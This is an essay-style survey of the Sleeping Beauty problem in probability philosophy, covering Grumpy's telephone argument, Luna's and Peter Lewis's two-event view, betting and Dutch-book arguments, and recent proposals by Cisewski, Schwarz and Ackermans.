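Piva and Ruffolo are thirders despite their one-toss box. They argue for 1/3 by introducing a character, Grumpy, who sits in another room and knows the rules. Beauty phones him each time she is woken. At the end of Monday the experimenters erase his memory of the day, so he never knows whether it is Monday or Tuesday.

While he waits, Grumpy gives credence 1/4 to each of the four combinations of coin and day, as Horgan's Beauty does. If the telephone rings, he can rule out heads-and-Tuesday, and his credence in heads falls to 1/3. Piva and Ruffolo argue that after the call he has the same information as Beauty, so her credence must equal his. They rely on the game theorist Robert Aumann's theorem that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot disagree about a claim if their present credences in it are common knowledge. Credences are common knowledge when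 each person knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on.

The theorem does not settle Beauty's case. Caie shows in *Agreement Theorems for Self-Locating Belief* that it can fail for people who have self-locating beliefs, even when they disagree about an ordinary fact such as how a coin landed. In his counterexample, two people share the same starting probabilities, in which who one is correlates with which world is actual. When each takes into account who they are, one has credence 1/4 in a fact about the world and the other has 3/4, and all of this is common knowledge. Caie also proves that agreement is guaranteed under certain further conditions, so Piva and Ruffolo would need to show that Beauty and Grumpy meet them. It is also unclear whether requiring agreement supports the thirder. Caie argues in *Agreement and Updating For Self-Locating Belief* that the usual thirder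 and halfer answers both conflict with the plausible principle that people who have pooled everything they know can rationally adopt a method that guarantees agreement about the world.

Grumpy also differs from Beauty in that his telephone might not have rung. On a silent Tuesday he would become certain of heads. Since silence would raise his credence above 1/2, a call has to lower it. The average of the two resulting credences, weighted by their probabilities, is his original credence, (3/4 × 1/3) + (1/4 × 1) = 1/2. Beauty, however, can never learn that she is not awake, and Burock objects to a whole family of thirder examples on this ground. In one, a person stays awake on both days and hears a bell on Monday after heads and on both days after tails. Burock agrees that the bell should lower the person's credence in heads to 1/3, but denies that anything about Beauty follows from this.

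This is too strict as a general rule. A patient who wakes after a risky operation has some evidence that the surgeon was competent, although she could never have learned that she had died. But the patient could estimate her chance of survival beforehand. Beauty was certain that she would wake at least once, and waking *today* gives her new information only if she first gives some credence to its being Tuesday after heads. Grumpy has that credence because he really does experience such Tuesdays. Beauty has it only if we accept Horgan's preliminary probability of 1/4, which halfers reject.

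Walleghem (2024), in *Stunned by Sleeping Beauty*, argues from an observer's credence to Beauty's without using Aumann's theorem. The observer, Prince Probability, looks in on Beauty's laboratory without knowing what day it is. If each awakening lasts an hour, Beauty is awake for one hour in 48 after heads and two after tails, so if the prince finds her awake, his credence in heads should be 1/3. Walleghem argues that Beauty learns nothing relevant from the visit, so her credence must already have been 1/3. A halfer can reply that the visit may itself be evidence, because a prince who visits once at a random time is twice as likely to find her awake after tails. Grumpy's case is harder for the halfer. Beauty makes a call at every awakening, so she can't learn anything from the call, and a halfer has to accept that Beauty and Grumpy could discuss the coin on the telephone, share everything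 they know and still disagree.

A variation by Burock shows why a halfer might accept that. Suppose that after heads Beauty sleeps for seven days following her Monday awakening, and that nothing else changes, so her awakenings are the same as before. If Grumpy waits by the telephone every day and forgets each day as it ends, he has eight days of waiting after heads and two after tails. Starting from 1/2 for heads, he gives 1/16 to each heads day and 1/4 to each tails day, and when the telephone rings his credence in heads becomes (1/16) / (1/16 + 1/2) = 1/9. To get 1/3 he would have to count his own days as a thirder would and start at 4/5 for heads, because eight of his ten possible days of waiting follow heads. In the original story he waits for two days however the coin lands, so he can reach 1/3 without first choosing between the halfer's and the thirder's ways of counting.

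## Can Beauty believe 1/2 and 1/3 at the same time?

On Groisman's account, Beauty wakes with a credence of 1/2 that the coin landed heads and a credence of 1/3 that she is in a heads-awakening. But she knows the rules of the experiment, so she knows that neither claim can be true without the other. Luna suspects that this is why Groisman's paper did not end the debate. He says most people are inclined to accept the equal-credence principle, which he labels PE, under which someone who knows that p is true if and only if q is true should have the same credence in both.

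PE follows from the ordinary rules of probability as long as a single set of credences covers both claims. If Beauty has credence 1/2 in heads and 1/3 in this being a heads-awakening, she must give at least 1/6 to the possibility that the coin landed heads but this is not a heads-awakening. She knows that cannot happen, so she should give it zero credence.

Elga openly relies on the principle. He says Beauty is certain that she is in H1 (heads and Monday) if and only if the coin landed heads, so finding her credence in H1 solves the problem. David Lewis also equates the two claims in arguing for 1/2. Groisman noticed the link and called it a "one-to-one logical cause-effect correspondence", but he said only that the two questions are different despite it. Luna adds that the reasoning in Groisman's 2013 paper with Hallakoun and Vaidman is in line with PE.

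When the box is full, a green ball can go in on the 417th toss and a red ball can come out at the end, so putting in a green ball and drawing one can have different probabilities without breaking any rule. The pair that resembles Beauty's claims is "the drawn ball is green" and "the toss that produced the drawn ball landed heads". Each of these is true exactly when the other is, and both have probability 1/3. The box therefore gives no example of PE failing, and Groisman needs some other reason to think it fails for Beauty.

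### Luna's two sample spaces

Luna tries to supply one by giving Beauty a random experiment of her own. At each awakening, she asks the experimenters which awakening she is in, and they tell her. Over many trials, about a third of the answers will be "the heads-awakening". By the strong law of large numbers, the relative frequency of an outcome in repeated independent trials approaches its probability, with probability 1. Luna concludes that the probability of a heads-awakening is 1/3. The same theorem, applied to the coin tosses, gives 1/2 for heads.

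The two experiments have different sample spaces. The toss has two possible futures as its outcomes, a world where the coin lands heads and a world where it lands tails. Beauty's inquiry has three outcomes, the centred worlds H1 (the Monday awakening after heads), T1 (the Monday awakening after tails) and T2 (the Tuesday awakening after tails). T1 and T2 are not rival futures, because both happen if the coin lands tails.

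Luna then asks what it means for p to be true whenever q is. For a single roll of a die, "even and greater than 3" and "either 4 or 6" are true of the same two outcomes, so they must have the same probability. When p belongs to one experiment and q to another, comparing them requires a combined sample space, whose members are pairs of outcomes. Luna argues that the ordinary worlds of the toss and the centred worlds of the awakening cannot always be combined. When they cannot, "whenever" has no precise meaning, and two claims can have the same truth value but different probabilities.

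He contrasts this with a case where PE does hold. Someone tosses a fair coin in one room. In a second room is a box of three cards, one marked "heads" and two marked "tails", and you draw a card at random. Before you look at it, someone tells you that the card matches the coin. There were six equally likely pairs of coin and card, and three of them match:

- heads with the heads card
- tails with the first tails card
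- tails with the second tails card

Before the message, your credence was 1/2 that the coin landed heads and 1/3 that you hold the heads card. Now both should be 1/3. The message lowered your credence that the coin landed heads because a match is twice as likely after tails.

Beauty's awakening always matches the coin, which makes her case look similar, but Luna thinks it differs because nobody has to tell her about the match. The rules guaranteed it from the start, so it gives her no information about the toss and no reason to move from 1/2.

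A defender of PE can use the same two rooms to argue the opposite. Before the message, you could hold 1/2 and 1/3 only because the coin and the card might not have matched. Once you knew they matched, the two probabilities had to be equal. Beauty never thought a mismatch possible, so she could never hold different probabilities.

### Two answers for Monday

Luna derives a contradiction to show that the two sample spaces cannot be combined. He starts with P(heads) = P(tails) = 1/2 from the toss and P(Monday) = 2/3 from the count of awakenings. If the coin landed heads, today is certainly Monday, and if it landed tails, the chance of Monday is 1/2.

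Suppose Beauty now learns that it is Monday. This was twice as likely given heads as given tails, and heads and tails began level, so heads is now twice as likely as tails:

P(heads | Monday) = 2/3.

But she can also put the figure for Monday directly into Bayes' rule:

P(heads | Monday) = P(Monday | heads) × P(heads) / P(Monday) = (1 × 1/2) / (2/3) = 3/4.

Luna takes the clash between 2/3 and 3/4 as evidence that the combined sample space does not exist. He compares this clash to the paradoxes of set theory, where an object that seems to exist does not.

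There is a simpler diagnosis. By the law of total probability, the chance of Monday is its chance given heads and its chance given tails, each weighted by how likely that result is:

P(Monday) = (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4.

The probability of 2/3 for Monday was therefore wrong for anyone who starts with 1/2 for heads. If Monday has probability 3/4 instead, Bayes' rule gives 2/3 for heads given Monday, and the contradiction disappears. As Luna notes, it also disappears if one keeps 2/3 for Monday and lowers heads to 1/3, because both calculations then give 1/2.

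The same contradiction can arise without any uncertainty about the time. Suppose half the pupils in a school are boys, and all the boys and half the girls wear caps. Then three-quarters of the pupils wear caps. Claiming that two-thirds of them do would contradict these figures, but that wouldn't show that boys and caps belong to different sample spaces.

Luna would answer that he cannot give up either number, because the law of large numbers supports both. But 1/2 is a frequency per toss, and 1/3 is a frequency per awakening. Elga and David Lewis both put H1, T1 and T2 into a single space without contradicting themselves. Elga assigns them credences of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, while Lewis assigns 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. So the spaces can be combined. The contradiction shows only that one cannot combine them and keep both of Luna's numbers, which a defender of PE would have expected.

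### Are ordinary claims a kind of centred claim?

Peter Lewis (2009), in *Credence and self-location*, had already reached the same pair of numbers. He gives 1/2 to the ordinary claim that the coin landed heads, and 1/3 to the centred claim that it landed heads and today is Monday. He argues against the assumption, defended by David Lewis in 1979, that an ordinary claim is a special kind of centred claim. On that view, "the coin landed heads" stands for every centred world in which it did. For Beauty on waking, H1 is the only such world, so heads and a heads-awakening are the same possibility and PE is trivially true.

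If the assumption is false, Peter Lewis can keep several principles that other solutions sacrifice. He keeps conditionalization and reflection, which he thinks thirders have to give up or modify, and the rule that credences should match known chances, which he thinks halfers have to give up. This is an advantage, but he has to give up PE, which few philosophers had thought of as optional. In another paper called *Sleeping Beauty* (2024), Ackermans used a version of PE as a premise and assumed that nobody would challenge it, reasoning that nobody writing about the problem ever had, although Peter Lewis and Luna had both done so.

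### Buying and selling the same ticket

If Beauty acts on both credences, a seller can take her money without knowing anything about the coin. At each awakening, she buys a ticket from him for 1/2 that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. She also sells him a ticket for 1/3 that pays 1 if this is a heads-awakening. Each price matches her credence, so both trades seem fair to her.

Either both tickets pay or neither does, so she owes on the second whatever she collects on the first. She paid 1/2 for the first and received 1/3 for the second, so she loses 1/6 at every awakening. Over 1,000 trials, with about 1,500 awakenings, she loses about 250.

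Peter Lewis considers a betting argument of this kind for PE, and Luna agrees with him that it does not apply to Sleeping Beauty, because Beauty's betting odds need not reflect her credences. Bradley and Leitgeb make the fullest case for separating the two in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, a reply to Christopher Hitchcock, who had argued that only a credence of 1/3 protects Beauty from a certain loss. Suppose her credence in heads is 1/2 throughout and she bets at even odds, staking £15 on tails on Sunday and £10 on heads at each awakening. If the coin lands heads, she loses £15 and wins £10. If it lands tails, she wins £15 and loses £10 twice, so she loses £5 overall in either case.

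Bradley and Leitgeb accept the arithmetic but deny that it shows what Beauty should believe. In one of their examples, someone offers you an even bet on a coin that has already landed. If it landed heads, all the money on the table is forged, though neither of you can tell. You should refuse to bet on heads even though your credence in heads is 1/2, because you could win only fake money and lose only real money.

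Their second example is closer to Beauty's situation. After tails, you receive two real offers of an even bet on heads. After heads, you receive one real offer and hallucinate another, in an order you don't know. Whenever you seem to receive an offer, it is equally likely to be the first tails offer, the second tails offer, the real heads offer or the hallucinated one. If you stake s, you lose s in the first two cases, win s in the third and win nothing in the fourth, so you lose s/4 on average. You should therefore refuse the bet, although your credence in heads is 1/2. In both examples, the size or existence of the bet depends on how the coin landed, and you can't detect this. Beauty is in the same position, because she gets a second bet only if that bet loses.

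Bradley and Leitgeb think Beauty's case differs only slightly from the hallucination case, in that she sleeps through the occasion instead of hallucinating an offer. A thirder will think the difference is much larger. Someone who might be hallucinating has four possibilities to consider, two of them with heads. Beauty knows she is awake, so she can rule out one of the heads possibilities, and if the remaining three keep equal credence, her credence in heads falls to 1/3. The example therefore shows that betting odds can differ from credences, but it doesn't show that Beauty's do.

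The defence of the two credences is incomplete. Beauty can escape the loss by refusing to pay 1/2 for the heads ticket, because she will buy it twice after tails. She would then price both tickets at 1/3, or both at 1/2 if the seller fills only one order per trial. The two tickets always pay the same, so no arrangement makes 1/2 the fair price of one and 1/3 the fair price of the other. She can still say she believes the two claims to different degrees, but the difference never affects what she should do.

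### The rival answers compared

We can also judge the position of Luna and Peter Lewis, which we might call the two-event view, by asking what happens when Beauty learns that it is Monday. On Luna's account, Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2 and her credence in a heads-awakening rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so the two are then equal.

| View | Heads, on waking | Heads, once Beauty knows it is Monday |
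|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| David Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double-halfers | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bostrom's hybrid | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two-event view | 1/2 for the toss, 1/3 for a heads-awakening | 1/2 for both |

The defence about repeated bets does not work for David Lewis's 2/3. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, notes that this credence exposes Beauty to a simple series of bets that loses money overall. For instance, she could sell a heads ticket for 1/2 on Sunday and buy it back for 2/3 after learning that it is Monday. Each trade happens exactly once, and she loses 1/6 however the coin lands.

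Double-halfers such as Mikaël Cozic avoid this by saying 1/2 both times. *Sleeping Beauty in a grain of rice* (2016) defends these values by arguing that Beauty should revise her beliefs about the world before her beliefs about where she is in it. The news that it is Monday is compatible with both heads and tails, so each keeps 1/2. She then moves her credence in T2 to T1.

Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, arrives at the same two values, and Ackermans counts him as a double-halfer. Bostrom was dissatisfied with both standard answers. If tails leads to a million awakenings, a thirder wakes up almost certain of tails, while a follower of David Lewis becomes almost certain of heads on hearing that it is Monday. Bostrom grants that his own model seems to violate Bayesian conditionalization, but he argues that it doesn't, because Beauty reasons from a different position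 once she has heard that it is Monday. He also accepts that a third of all awakenings would be heads-awakenings if the experiment were repeated. He denies that this settles the probability in a single run, because one should reason differently about merely possible awakenings than about actual ones. Luna objects that probability, unlike statistics, also deals with merely possible cases.

A case by Michael Titelbaum, which Luna discusses, causes trouble for double-halfers. The experimenters toss the usual coin on Monday night and toss it again on Tuesday night, whatever happened on Monday. When Beauty wakes, how confident should she be that today's toss will land heads? The answer should surely be 1/2. But today's toss lands heads if it is Monday and Monday's toss lands heads, or if it is Tuesday and Tuesday's toss does. A double-halfer who splits her tails credence equally between the days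 gets

1/2 + (1/4 × 1/2) = 5/8.

Luna gets the right answer by reading the first possibility as a heads-awakening, with credence 1/3:

1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2) = 1/2.

This counts in favour of the two-event view over the double-halfers' view, but it is also the thirder's calculation. Under Luna's general rule, "heads" has to mean "this is a heads-awakening" whenever Beauty considers the coin together with the day. Beauty therefore uses the thirder's numbers for every question that involves the day, and answers 1/2 only when asked about the toss alone.

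That 1/2 is hard to keep separate from Beauty's other credences. Suppose the experimenters always tell her the day a few minutes after she wakes. If they say Monday, her credence in heads will be 1/2, and if they say Tuesday, it will be 0, since she would not be awake on Tuesday after heads. Luna gives Monday a probability of 2/3, so the weighted average of these future credences is 1/3, as in Elga's calculation, but Beauty's present credence in heads is supposed to be 1/2. Luna could reply that this average mixes the two sample spaces, but Beauty knows what she may be about to hear and how she will respond.

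### Assumptions about evidence

Jessi Cisewski and colleagues (2016), whose work Luna also examines, explain the disagreement without distinguishing two events. They ask only for Beauty's credence that the coin landed heads, and attribute the different answers to assumptions about her evidence. They count everything she is aware of at a given moment as evidence, including every ache and bodily function. She updates on the fact that she has this exact evidence at that time on at least one of the days when she is awake.

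Tails gives her two chances to have that evidence, unless the second day merely repeats the first. Suppose any particular body of evidence is equally likely at each awakening, and let r be the chance, after tails, that Tuesday's evidence is identical to Monday's. Her credence in heads is then

P(heads) = 1 / (3 − r).

The answer is 1/2 if Tuesday is certain to be an exact repetition of Monday (r = 1) and 1/3 if an exact repetition is impossible (r = 0). Values of r in between give answers between 1/3 and 1/2. A real sleeper is very unlikely to feel the same aches in the same way twice, so in practice the formula gives an answer very close to 1/3. She still couldn't tell the days apart, because she could wake with a stiff neck on either day.

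In Groisman's account, halfers and thirders answer different questions, while Cisewski and colleagues have them answer the same question with different assumptions. Luna replies that neither party seems committed to such assumptions about aches, and that Beauty knows something stronger than the fact she updates on in their model, namely that she is in one of the awakenings now. Ackermans similarly objected in *Sleeping Beauty* that the model leaves out her knowledge that the experimenters have woken her today.

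### Beauty's dreams

The dispute over that last piece of knowledge continues. In June 2026 Ackermans argued that David Lewis's own principles rule out 1/2. Suppose that on both mornings, before anyone would wake her, Beauty has a dream in which she knows she is dreaming. She has learned nothing relevant to the coin, so her credence in heads is still 1/2. Part of that is credence in heads-and-Tuesday, so her credence in heads-and-Monday, d, must be less than 1/2. When the experimenters wake her, she rules out heads-and-Tuesday, and her credence in heads becomes d / (d + 1/2), which is less than 1/2. If she had divided her credence in heads equally between the two days, d is 1/4 and the result is 1/3.

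The calculation resembles Horgan's, except that Beauty actually holds the preliminary credences while she dreams. A halfer could object that the original Beauty doesn't dream. Ackermans answers that a dream like this contains no evidence about the coin, so it should not change what she believes afterwards.

Wolfgang Schwarz (2025) offered a new defence of David Lewis's position, proposing that on Sunday Beauty should choose the rule for updating that will make her later credences as accurate as possible, averaged over the occasions when she applies it. This gives heads a credence of 1/2 when she wakes and 2/3 after she learns that it is Monday. Ackermans objects that the result depends on when the experimenters give the drug. In Schwarz's version, they erase Beauty's memory of Monday only after tails. In Lewis's version they erase it either way, and the same principle gives 1/3 on waking.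 In Elga's, they give the drug after every awakening, and it gives 3/7. These differences affect only what Beauty remembers on Wednesday, so they shouldn't change her answer on Monday. Ackermans repairs the principle so that it gives 1/2 in all three versions, but finds that the figure drops to about 0.42 if Beauty also cares how accurate she will be after learning that it is Monday.

Ackermans concedes that the dreaming argument does not refute double-halfers. The argument also treats "the coin landed heads" as equivalent to "it is heads and Monday, or heads and Tuesday", so anyone who rejects PE can resist it. Luna could accept 1/3 as Beauty's credence in a heads-awakening but deny that it must also be her credence that the coin landed heads.
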